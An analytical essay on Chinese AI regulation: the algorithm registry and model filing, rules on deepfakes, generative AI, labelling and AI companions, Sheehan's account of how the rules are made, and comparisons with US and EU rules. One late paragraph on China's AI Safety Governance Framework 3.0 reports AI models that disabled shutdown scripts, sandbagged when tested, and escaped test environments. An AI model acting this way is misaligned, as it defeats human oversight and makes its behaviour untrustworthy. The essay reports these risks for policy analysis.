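# The case that China's AI regulation is more sophisticated and closer to Western rules than assumed

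## The claim and the Chinese rules it concerns

China has no single law on artificial intelligence. Since 2021 its regulators have issued narrower rules on recommendation feeds, deepfakes, chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated content. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the party-state body that regulates the Chinese internet, has led on most of them. Some analysts who read these documents closely argue that outsiders underrate them. They say the rules are more detailed, shaped by more people, and closer to American and European rules than most commentators assume.

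In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Matt Sheehan criticises two habits of foreign commentators. Some dismiss China's AI rules as meaningless because Xi Jinping and the Chinese Communist Party can disregard them whenever they like. Others use the rules to support arguments about competition with China. Sheehan cites Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, who called China's efforts a "wake up call" and warned against letting a rival write the rules for AI. Sheehan accepts that both positions have some basis, but says the people who hold them tend not to look at what the rules require, although the requirements shape products that Chinese companies sell at home and export.

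Three years later, Madeline Carr (2026) made a similar complaint in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, an article for The Conversation that described a "China-shaped hole" in the American debate. Her main target was a plan by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to slow the development of powerful models. The plan starts with independent evaluators inside companies, followed by regulation and coordination among democracies, with agreements with China last. Carr objects that China already has an extensive system of assessment, filing and oversight. This is a fair correction to anyone who thinks China has no rules, but a weaker objection to Amodei's ordering, since someone could know the Chinese rules well and still expect an agreement between rivals to come last.

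The analysts' case contains three claims, and any of them could hold without the others:

- China's AI rules are detailed and binding.
- They emerge from debate among many actors, including scholars, companies, journalists and competing ministries.
- They overlap with Western rules.

A ministry could write a long, enforceable rule without consulting anybody, and two governments could publish similar rules that neither enforces. Sheehan mainly argues that China's rules are detailed and grew out of debate. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding and his co-authors compare documents to argue that Chinese and Western rules overlap. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, mostly documents Chinese safety policy and research in its "State of AI Safety in China" reports. A reader can accept all of this without approving of the rules. Sheehan himself describes information control as a central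 goal of all three regulations he studied.

### What the rules require

The earliest of the binding rules covers recommendation algorithms, the software that selects and ranks what people see in a feed, a search page or an online shop. The CAC and three other government bodies issued it on 31 December 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) provides the full text in English. The rule also covers "dispatching and decision-making" algorithms, so a delivery platform that assigns orders to riders must comply.

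Much of it concerns content. Providers must "uphold mainstream value orientations", and Article 11 requires them to set up manual intervention and to present approved material in prominent places such as front pages, hot-search lists and pop-up windows. Article 14 forbids them to manipulate the same kinds of list to influence public opinion. Together, the two articles require a platform to favour the official line in its hot-search list but forbid it to manipulate the list for its own purposes.

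Other articles would look familiar to a European consumer lawyer. Users can switch off personalised recommendations, delete the tags a platform has attached to them, and get an explanation when an algorithm has a major influence on their rights and interests. Platforms that assign work must protect workers' pay and rest, including in the algorithms that allocate orders and calculate rewards. Sellers may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices.

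The penalties depend on which rule a company breaks. A company that denies users the off switch, or fails to file its algorithm, faces a warning and an order to fix the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, regulators can suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (at most about $15,000). For a large platform, the suspension is a bigger threat than the fine. For violations of the articles on workers, pricing and mainstream values, the provisions set no penalties of their own and refer regulators to other laws.

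The next set of rules, finalized in November 2022 and in force since January 2023, covers "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio or video, including deepfakes. According to Sheehan, providers must put a conspicuous label on synthetic content that might confuse or mislead the public, register users under their real names, and prompt users to get consent from anyone whose personal information they edit. The content must also "adhere to the correct political direction". China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, reports that neither providers nor users may make or spread false news with these tools, and that a provider that finds someone doing so must refute the falsehood, keep records and report to the authorities. It also reports that companies offering tools for editing faces or voices must carry out a safety assessment.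 Article 18, in a translation hosted by the legal database CYRILLA, forbids anyone from deleting, altering or concealing the labels.

ChatGPT came out five days after the CAC finalised those provisions. The Library of Congress reported in *China* (2023) that the CAC and six other regulators had issued separate measures for generative AI by 10 July 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and do not cover research and development that the public cannot access. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, an overview for lawyers, providers must use lawful training data, protect personal information, prevent discriminatory or unlawful output, handle complaints and safeguard minors. Chatbot output must also represent "core socialist values".

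Article 4 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers to "take effective measures" to improve the accuracy and reliability of what their systems generate, but not to ensure that it is accurate. An earlier draft required output to be true and accurate, which no provider of a language model could have guaranteed. The same article also protects other people's reputation, privacy and image rights.

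Separate measures on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. The earlier deep synthesis provisions had required a label in a "reasonable position", which left companies to guess at the details. According to Legal 500, the newer measures require both an explicit label that users can see and an implicit identifier in the file's metadata. The requirements differ for text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Platforms that distribute content must check for the embedded identifiers and notify their users, so the duty no longer rests only on the company whose tool made the content. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out the technical details.

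### How a company files an algorithm

The 2021, 2022 and 2023 rules all rely on the algorithm registry, a government database in which Chinese providers must file information about certain algorithms, along with a security self-assessment. This applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilisation capabilities", phrases that cover a great deal in practice. In *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, a law firm's guide to filing, Wang and Yang point to an earlier CAC regulation that counts forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, livestreaming and mini-programs. They advise companies to assume that any service offering information to the public may qualify.

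Companies file online in two stages, which the Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* sets out for local companies. A company first registers itself. Once officials have approved its details, it files the algorithm and the product that uses it. It supplies four documents: a letter of commitment, an account of how it meets its responsibility for algorithm security, the self-assessment report, and the text it proposes to make public. Under the 2021 provisions, it must file within ten working days of launching the service. If the paperwork is complete, regulators have 30 working days to accept the filing and issue a number, which the company must display on its site or app. If the filed information changes, the company must update it within ten working days. One app can need several filings, and Sheehan reports that some companies have had to make more than five, each for a different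 algorithm.

Regulators receive much more information than they publish. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) inferred this from screenshots in the registry's user manual. A company must name every open-source and self-built dataset it used to train the algorithm, give the source of the data, and state whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information. It does not appear to hand over the algorithm or its code, although some foreign observers had assumed it did.

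The self-assessment is submitted as a PDF and is not made public. Its title uses *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security", and the manual does not define the term. Sheehan and Du thought the assessment might deal mostly with controlling online speech, or might also cover misuse and attacks on the model. They could not tell whether a typical assessment was cursory or comprehensive.

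The public gets a short description of the algorithm's basic principle, how it operates, where the company uses it and for what purpose. A typical example is *阿里云盘算法服务说明*, the notice for Alibaba's cloud storage service, Aliyun Drive. It explains that an algorithm scans the files users upload, store or share for pornography, gambling, fraud, "feudal superstition" and other forbidden material, grades each hit by confidence, and handles it accordingly. The notice doesn't include how often the scan is wrong. Sheehan and Du found the early filings so general that an outsider could have guessed their contents. Chinese scholars have made similar criticisms. Liu (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, criticizes the lack of a proper disclosure mechanism and adds that the legal nature of filing is in dispute.

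A second, much harder filing has developed alongside the registry for chatbots and other public generative AI. Bit Wise's pseudonymous article *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, calls the ordinary registration largely a formality and the large-model filing a real test. The Guangzhou guide describes the steps. The company gets a form from the provincial CAC office, assesses its own model, and submits its training-data annotation rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also provides test accounts with and without its extra content filters, which lets officials see how the model behaves unfiltered. If the provincial office is dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model or the paperwork and tries again. If the model passes, the central CAC reviews it again before issuing a number. A product that only calls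 another company's filed model goes through a lighter registration with no security assessment report.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who says lawyers have observed that many firms now only register their assessments with local CAC offices. It also quotes Sheehan, who holds that officials turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The interviews favour Sheehan's view, at least for products aimed at the public, because regulators got access before launch and could keep a model offline. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also supports his view, reporting that some companies waited several months for approval and that others gave up on generative AI and moved to industrial applications.

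This is good evidence that the rules are binding, and it comes more from practice than from the legal text. Article 17 of the 2023 measures only refers companies to security assessments and to the existing filing procedure, which recommendation algorithms went through after launch. Someone who read only the text would underestimate how strict the system had become. Every insider Bit Wise spoke to expected content security to come first in officials' tests.

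### Rules, standards and frameworks

Analysts call most of these rules vertical, meaning that each targets one kind of application. A horizontal law, such as the European Union's AI Act, covers a technology across its uses. Sheehan adds that no regulation is perfectly one or the other, and that China's approach is also iterative, in that regulators issue a new rule when an existing one proves inadequate. This lets them move quickly and reuse tools such as the registry, but it also creates overlapping rules, which burdens companies. For instance, companies file most generative AI models under the deep synthesis provisions even though generative AI has its own measures.

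The pattern continued in 2026 with rules for AI companions that simulate a human personality, which took effect in July. But ethics review measures that took effect in March apply to most AI activities, which makes them look horizontal. The legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026 included a general AI law, but no official draft has appeared.

Documents about AI in China also differ in legal force, a distinction foreign summaries often miss. The four sets of rules above are binding. Technical standards spell out how to comply. Mandatory national standards carry the code GB, and recommended ones carry GB/T. Many of the AI standards come from TC260, the Chinese standards committee for cybersecurity. TC260 also publishes technical documents that have no legal force but matter a good deal in practice, such as its 2024 security requirements for generative AI. Jia, in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*,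 a policy brief from Tsinghua University, points out that these requirements are not mandatory but give officials a reference for judging whether a service is secure. A company that needs a filing number therefore has good reason to take them into account, since its examiner may be using them.

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is even further from being law. The committee has issued three versions, in 2024, 2025 and 2026, as guidance on AI risks and countermeasures, and companies are not required to follow it. Carr calls version 3.0 Beijing's "latest set of measures" and places it directly after the binding rules, so a reader could easily mistake it for one. This matters for her argument because the dangers she says now alarm Silicon Valley, such as help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons or humans losing control of advanced systems, appear in her account under the voluntary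 framework. The binding rules she describes deal with content, data, users and workers.

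## How the rules are made: Matt Sheehan's studies

The claim that China's AI rules come out of real debate depends mostly on Sheehan's work and a method he calls "reverse engineering". Sheehan starts with a finished regulation, splits it into its terms, concepts and requirements, and traces each one back to its source. He draws on state media, academic articles, company reports, earlier rules and conversations with people who had advised on the drafts. Officials do most of the drafting in private, but the finished text and much of the earlier debate are public.

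In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) followed the term "algorithmic recommendation" through state media. Before late 2016 it appeared every couple of months in articles about business and technology. Then mentions increased, and several articles attacked Toutiao, an app whose algorithm picked news for each reader. Zhang Yiming, the founder of Toutiao's parent company ByteDance, had told a business magazine in December 2016 that the app needed no editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, rebutted him that month, and in September 2017 its website published attacks on recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days. Until then the party could always hold a person responsible for featuring a story, and it worried that software was now making that choice. That worry became the core of the rules the CAC issued four years later.

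Sheehan generalises from such histories to a "policy funnel" with four layers:

- Real-world events, such as a new technology or a scandal, create a problem and limit what regulators can do about it.
- Xi Jinping's priorities and party ideology determine what counts as a problem and which answers are unacceptable.
- In the "world of ideas", scholars, think tanks, journalists and company lobbyists argue about solutions.
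- Party and state bureaucracies turn some of those ideas into rules, and compete with each other while doing it.

Ideas don't pass through the layers in a fixed order, and Sheehan thinks most of the work on AI rules has happened in the last two. Many outsiders would disagree because they assume Xi decides everything important. Sheehan replies that state media often describe Xi as directing policy in other areas but have not done so for the AI rules, and that the rules lack the uncompromising style of his personal interventions. Sheehan words this argument from absence cautiously, and he accepts that nobody will adopt a rule that contradicts Xi's stated wishes.

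The CAC knows more about controlling content than about machine learning, so it relies on outside experts. According to Sheehan, officials may consult more than a hundred of them on a single regulation and ask some to draft parts of it. A CAC bureau circulates its text to other bureaus and then to other ministries, publishes a draft for comment, revises it, and sends it to the ministries again. Ministries that co-sign can get provisions they want added. China's antitrust authority became a co-signer of the 2021 rules between the draft and the final version, and a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition appeared at the same stage. Sheehan infers that the authority asked for the ban, which seems likely.

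### Delivery workers and the 2021 rules

The protection for workers in the 2021 rules is Sheehan's best example, because it has no obvious connection to the CAC's usual concerns. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation of food delivery. Meituan and Ele.me controlled 98 percent of the market, and their algorithms set delivery times so short that riders ran red lights and rode against traffic. The article, which went viral, relied heavily on Chinese sociologists who had spent years surveying riders and whose work built on American research about algorithms. Ele.me responded by letting customers choose to wait five more minutes, which many commentators dismissed as shifting the burden onto customers.

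In July 2021 the State Council, China's cabinet, called on platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and calculate pay. Later that month seven agencies told delivery companies to stop using "the strictest algorithm" and adopt a "moderate" one. The CAC then put worker protections into its own regulation. Sheehan is inconsistent about whether they were in the August draft or were added between it and the December text, but either way they followed the July measures. Advisers involved in the drafting told him that the *Renwu* article and the outcry had prompted the clause, which the timing alone could only suggest.

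The clause's origin doesn't show whether anyone enforces it or it has helped riders. An engineering manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm became a top priority, and Meituan stated in its registry filing that it calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. Sheehan did not study the effect on riders, but he mentions anecdotal evidence that their work is still gruelling and precarious.

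The case also shows who gets to take part. Riders had been striking for years before the article, and police often detained the leaders. Shortly after a rider set himself on fire over unpaid wages in January 2021, police arrested a prominent labour organiser. Sheehan describes this as a familiar combination, in which the state arrests organisers and also writes policy to address their grievances. So the riders' complaint reached the rules through journalists and sociologists, while riders who pressed it themselves risked detention. It is fair to call what the experts were doing a debate, but not everyone affected by a rule was free to campaign for a better one.

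### How "deepfakes" became "deep synthesis"

Companies also influence the rules, though not always to their own benefit. Chinese concern about deepfakes surged in February 2019, when an internet user called "Face Change Bro" replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama. Within months, legislators had amended the civil code to ban such infringements of a person's likeness. A popular face-swapping app then caused a second outcry, and the CAC hurriedly issued a rule on audio and video that November. When the party's Central Committee set out its legal priorities in December 2020, it still used the word "deepfakes" (深度伪造), which contains the Chinese for "forgery".

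Tencent, which owns WeChat and large film and games businesses, had good commercial reasons to want a word other than "deepfake". In May 2020 its research institute published a report that called "deepfake" an unscientific label for AI-generated content in general and proposed "deep synthesis" (深度合成) instead. The institute acknowledged the risks of fraud and election interference and surveyed American and European bills, but urged governments not to rush. Chinese state media had never used the term before the report. In January 2022 the CAC put it in the title of its draft regulation.

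Sheehan could not establish how the term got into the rule. Tencent's lobbyists may have pushed for it, or officials may have picked it up from general use. Tencent probably got a rule with a milder tone, but its report may also have backfired by widening the rule's scope. Regulators adopted Tencent's broad definition along with its vocabulary, and a rule that began with face swaps ended up covering AI-generated text and image enhancement.

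Foreign ideas entered through the same channels. Almost every early article on deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research. While the CAC was consulting on the 2021 rules, one expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms that city agencies use. Sheehan thinks this may have inspired the algorithm registry, although the legal scholar Liu Deliang had proposed a Chinese registry in 2016. Both systems give the public a basic description of what an algorithm does, but New York's helps residents monitor their government, while China's mainly helps the government monitor companies. The registry therefore overlaps only partly with Western practice. Sheehan writes that the rules in general give citizens meaningful protection from Chinese companies but not from the party-state.

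### The generative AI draft and its final text

The CAC's April 2023 draft on generative AI required output to be "true and accurate." It also required providers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which for a language model means text from millions of websites, and prohibited data that infringed intellectual property rights. Sheehan reported an unusually active debate among scholars, companies and officials about how to keep control of content without stifling a young industry.

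The final measures, issued that July, dropped the requirement to guarantee accuracy, and Sheehan added a note to his paper calling the new version "significantly less restrictive".

This is decent evidence that a published draft is open to change, but weaker evidence about who changed it, because Sheehan left the detailed history to a later paper. Lobbying and scholarly criticism probably mattered. But he also writes that changes in technology and the economy were altering how the state weighed political security against AI development, so officials might have relaxed the text anyway.

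Some of the strictness also moved into a draft standard with numerical tests for models, which a Chinese standards body published in October 2023. Less than 4 percent of each training dataset could be objectionable, and over 90 percent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. The critics had won in the sense that companies now had a numerical target they could work towards, unlike a requirement of truth. But nobody seems to have won, or even openly made, the argument that the state should stop testing models on ideology. Sheehan says that Chinese debate in general leaves a lot of room to argue about technical policy, but that few participants go against party ideology and the range of politically sensitive topics has grown under Xi.

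### Motives, and what other countries could copy

Sheehan ranks the motives behind the rules. The first is to control information, which the party expects to bring political and social stability. The second is to deal with AI's effects on people's lives, which he thinks foreigners overlook, and the third is to make China the world leader in AI. Being a global leader in AI regulation is only a "nice-to-have".

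Sheehan has good reason to put regulatory leadership last. A government trying to impress the world would not have started with recommendation algorithms, which hardly featured in international discussions of AI governance, or left the term "artificial intelligence" out of the regulation. Chinese policy analysts had hoped to learn from the EU's AI Act, but Europe moved slowly, so China had to go first. Regulatory leadership may matter more to China today. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, reported in late 2025 that Zhou Hui, a senior legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had called for a national AI law partly to gain influence over global rules. Still, he was trying to persuade the government, which doesn't show that it has acted on his argument.

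Sheehan also thinks other countries can learn from the structure of China's rules even if they reject the content. Disclosure forms, model audits and performance tests can support either censorship or democratic oversight of automated decisions, depending on the country. Regulators also learn by using these tools. At an early meeting about ByteDance's algorithms, CAC officials understood so little that company staff resorted to metaphors and simplified language. Sheehan considers such meetings awkward but necessary, because officials find out what they don't know and whom to hire.

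This argument is convincing for something like a standard disclosure form, but less so for the registry as it works now, because much of the registry's power comes from officials' discretion over which filings to accept. A government that wanted the same effect would have to give its own regulators similar discretion, which is a much bigger change than adopting a form.

### Later tests of the model

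If Sheehan is right, regulators should keep relaxing draft rules where companies can show that a requirement is impractical. The 2026 rules on AI companions are consistent with this. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* compares the December 2025 draft with the version that the CAC and four other agencies issued on 10 April 2026. The draft applied to all "human-like" AI, while the final rules cover only services that provide "continuous emotional interaction" and exempt educational tutoring bots and productivity assistants. The draft also required a human to take over the conversation in emergencies such as suicidal thoughts. The final rules instead require providers to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

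The child protection rules became stricter. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual family members, users under 14 need a parent's consent, and providers must build separate modes for different age groups, where the draft had called for only one mode. Regulators dropped requirements that would have been hard to meet at scale but added duties where they presumably cared more about the outcome, so they weren't simply giving in to industry. The newsletter had predicted that the hard-to-scale requirements would be dropped, which gives some support to the general picture, but comparing the two texts doesn't show who persuaded whom.

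Sheehan's prediction of a comprehensive AI law was clearly wrong. In 2023 he expected a "capstone" law to follow the narrower rules, as the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 had followed years of piecemeal internet regulation. He gave no firm date but thought a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024, which did not happen. In late 2025, AI Safety in China described the law as still under consideration but not urgent, and Zhou himself admitted that legal scholars did not agree on the need for one. Meanwhile, in October 2025, the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. AI Safety in China summarised the article as promising support for AI research and better ethics guidelines, risk monitoring and safety oversight.

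Scholars are still proposing a unified AI law. In April 2026 a group at Nanjing University published the third expert proposal, a "basic law" that would leave the details to later regulations and runs to 13 pages, compared with about 30 for each of the earlier two. It would ban large-scale unlawful surveillance and restrict how the state itself uses AI, so academics can at least propose protections that the CAC's rules lack. But AI Safety in China also reported that two articles in state media that month argued against a unified law, one because conditions were "not ripe". In November *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary by the news aggregator AiSeek, mentioned planned legislation on data and computing power alongside new safety standards, but gave no timetable.

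Three expert drafts have not led to a statute, which might suggest that the world of ideas matters less than Sheehan thinks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary from September 2025, similarly argues that academics still debate AI governance intensely, but that the government has become more cautious and much of the debate seems to have little influence on policy. The companion rules are some evidence against this view. Experts probably have real influence once the CAC has decided to regulate something, but much less over whether the state legislates at all.

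### Three versions of the safety framework

Since 2024, much of the expert input has gone into TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 1.0 sorted risks into those inherent in the technology, those from its applications, and indirect effects on society. Geopolitechs likens version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0, from September 2025, to an instruction manual. Version 2.0 has more than 30 measures for developers, operators and users.

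Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, picked out three changes in version 2.0:

- It contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. TC260 warned that criminals could use them to train "malicious models", but its countermeasure was little more than a call for better assessment of how flaws spread.
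- TC260 warned that terrorists might obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through AI, and proposed keeping sensitive data in those fields out of training sets.
- It dealt at greater length with loss of human control, and suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

Sheehan and Singer think TC260 wrote the framework mainly for Chinese regulators and developers, partly because it released the framework during a domestic cybersecurity week even though the UN General Assembly was only a week away. That makes the framework better evidence of what Chinese experts believe than a diplomatic document. They also found that such guidance quickly turns into standards. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard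 for grading risks.

They couldn't tell how the party ranks the nearly thirty risks in the document. The state think tank CAICT offered a partial answer that November. According to AI Safety in China, it gave loss of control over highly advanced AI a "medium-low" priority because the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term.

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), research institutes, companies and one of the CAC's own technical centres worked on it under the CAC's guidance. Like the earlier versions, it is voluntary, but law professor Wen Yuheng, interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), called it a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products.

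Most of the new material in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is about systems that act. It has sections on AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and on robots and other AI with a physical body. For agents, it covers stolen credentials, excessive permissions, hijacked goals and corrupted memory. It also describes models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and intruded into real external systems. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself recursively and that its development might outpace human control. These concerns are familiar from Western AI safety research. Other parts are more specific to China's position. TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority", and its list of safety risks includes other countries' export controls, because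 they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

China's leaders have started to use similar language. DigiChina's *Forum* identified Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 as his first known mention of losing control of AI specifically, though its contributors doubted that he meant this in the way alignment researchers do. In May, a speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* had said that groups within China were raising these issues and making some progress with the leadership, which was still undecided.

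In November, the party's theory journal *Qiushi* published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Other readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The article did not call for slowing down. By Sheehan's method, it looks like an early signal of regulation, as the attacks on Toutiao were in 2017, but those took four years to lead to a rule.

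## What comparisons of the texts show, and what they imply for cooperation

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim, Jeffrey Ding and five colleagues (2025) looked for overlap between Chinese and American documents on AI. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including government policies, corporate white papers and the technical papers that companies publish with new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to see how each country presents its priorities at home.

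Researchers read each document line by line in its original language and tagged passages about particular risks or methods of governance. This gave them 430 quotations, 241 Chinese and 189 American. They then graded the overlap on each topic:

- **Strong:** most or all of the material showed both countries understanding the topic in the same way.
- **Moderate:** there was some agreement, but also key differences.
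- **Weak:** most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; convening companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | New rules and institutions; external audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
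| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilots and testbeds |

The two countries agreed more about the risks of AI than about how to address them. Overlap was strong on the risk that users know too little about an AI system, but weak on disclosure as a remedy. Siddiqui and colleagues explain only their strong and moderate grades, so the reasons for the weak ones, such as the grade for liability, are unclear. The weak grade for privacy may not mean much, because they focused on AI documents and left out China's Personal Information Protection Law.

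Even the strong grades mostly reflect agreement about concepts. On transparency, the American evidence is a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, while the Chinese evidence includes the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, which require platforms to tell users how they select content.

Some of the moderate grades look generous. Both countries had a kind of registration, but the criteria differed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences. China's registry covers services that could sway or mobilise the public. A chatbot that uses a small model but has many users might have to register in China without meeting the American threshold for reporting.

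Chinese and American officials have both named chemical hazards as a danger of AI, but they test for different things. CAICT, the Chinese state think tank, included hazardous chemicals among more than 20 items in a safety benchmark for language models, and classed them under "content security" as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order called for an assessment of how much AI would help someone build a chemical or biological weapon beyond what the internet already offers, weighed against how much it could help defenders. A model could pass a content test by refusing to provide a nerve agent recipe and still help a weapon-maker a lot by answering a series of innocent-looking questions. CAICT later renamed the category to refer to "red lines", but Siddiqui and colleagues thought the benchmark still dealt more with a model's output than with what it enables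 people to do.

### How much weight the study can bear

The American sample is narrow. Executive-branch documents, mainly Biden's order, which Donald Trump rescinded in January 2025, supplied 161 of the 189 American quotations. On the Chinese side, only 82 of 241 quotations came from party or state bodies, while 115 came from companies. Much of the study therefore compares one American president's policy with Chinese corporate white papers. Siddiqui and colleagues defend using company documents because companies help write standards and show how regulations work in practice. This is reasonable, but a Tencent white paper doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything.

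The researchers found their government documents through a database called Digital Policy Alert and through Concordia AI's 2023 report on AI safety in China. Concordia was looking for material about safety, so its selection probably reflects the concerns of Western safety researchers more than Chinese AI policy as a whole does. The researchers did not formally measure how consistently different people coded the same text. Two of them graded each case of overlap independently and settled disagreements by discussion, which helps, but another team could easily draw the line between "moderate" and "weak" somewhere else.

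The study also covers a single moment, so it can show overlap but not convergence, although it sometimes uses the word "convergence". Both countries have since changed their positions. In 2024, TC260 mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in one draft of a standard and removed the mention from a later draft, but by September 2025 its safety framework discussed them openly. So China moved towards the concerns in Biden's order after the US had dropped it.

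American rules have meanwhile become narrower in places. *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026) reports that Colorado replaced its law on high-risk AI with a more limited one that avoids mentioning discrimination, and that the White House wants a "minimally burdensome national standard". Overlap has probably grown on weapons and shrunk on bias, but we would need to repeat the study with 2026 documents to be confident of either.

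### The same aim in different rules

*The Anatomy of AI Rules* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024), a broader comparison, found the same mixture of shared aims and different requirements. It coded 11 rulebooks from seven jurisdictions, using 74 regulatory requirements drawn from the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Governments often shared objectives such as safety and transparency, but they prioritised the principles differently and used different requirements to carry out the same principle. Even where two governments chose the same requirement, differences of detail made it hard for a company to comply with both.

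Siddiqui and colleagues report that Giardini and Fritz found real alignment between Chinese and American rules on algorithmic discrimination and cybersecurity. But the American rules tended to prohibit things where the Chinese rules required a licence, and the two countries had very different standards for moderating content.

Chee correctly lists clear labelling of AI-generated content as a requirement in both China and the EU, but this summary omits details. China's 2025 measures require visible labels, hidden identifiers and platform checks, and they apply to text as well as images, audio and video.

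Article 50 of the EU AI Act also covers text, and requires companies that provide generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Whoever uses the system must openly disclose that content is AI-generated or manipulated if it is a deepfake or text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Such text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties.

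California's AI Transparency Act, which legislators passed in 2024 and later postponed to August 2026, does not cover text. It applies to providers with more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and offer a free tool that detects content made by their own systems. Under a later amendment, large platforms must start checking for these hidden disclosures in 2027.

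The rules overlap substantially, more than most people would guess. All three governments chose a hidden mark as the basic tool, so a company that complied in China would already have much of what it needed to comply elsewhere, although it might have to change the format. China's rule is the broadest, particularly on visible labels. It also belongs to a different system, where real-name registration is already in place, so an identifier that helps viewers recognise a fake could also help officials find the person who made it.

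### The dispute over *anquan*

Critics of the overlap argument say that matching words can hide opposite requirements. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, argued this in 2025 against Western researchers, including Sheehan, who saw Chinese views on AI safety converging with their own. For the party, the "security" in *anquan* means, first of all, its own hold on power.

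Colville's main evidence is a set of standards that the CAC released in March 2025 in the name of AI safety. Developers must "red-team" their models, which means trying to provoke bad answers, using a bank of at least 2,000 questions updated monthly. The standards list 31 risks. Some match international concerns, but violations of "core socialist values" come first. A body involved in the drafting also helped write sample questions that treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". A Chinese and an American company could therefore both truthfully report that they red-team their models, even though the Chinese company is partly testing for political loyalty.

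Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's efforts instead. Alibaba's model recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. The test was small, but later results agree with it. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC) found in its *Digital Rights Report* (2026) that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 would not evaluate Xi Jinping or explain what happened on 4 June 1989, but readily evaluated Trump.

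Some models from outside China also refuse political requests. HRIC also cites a study by Meta's Oversight Board of ten leading models, some from outside China. When a request for political criticism concerned a restrictive country, the models declined 34 percent of the time. For more permissive countries the figure was 14 percent. Still, a developer outside China can choose to fix this, but a Chinese developer needs the CAC's approval to launch.

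A September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, gives critics further support. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from the Special Competitive Studies Project in Washington, reports that Chen set out six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security. He warned that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. SCSP's analyst Channing Lee concludes that Americans argue about safety versus speed, while the Chinese argue mostly about control versus speed. She also asks whose control Xi means when he calls for AI to stay under "human control".

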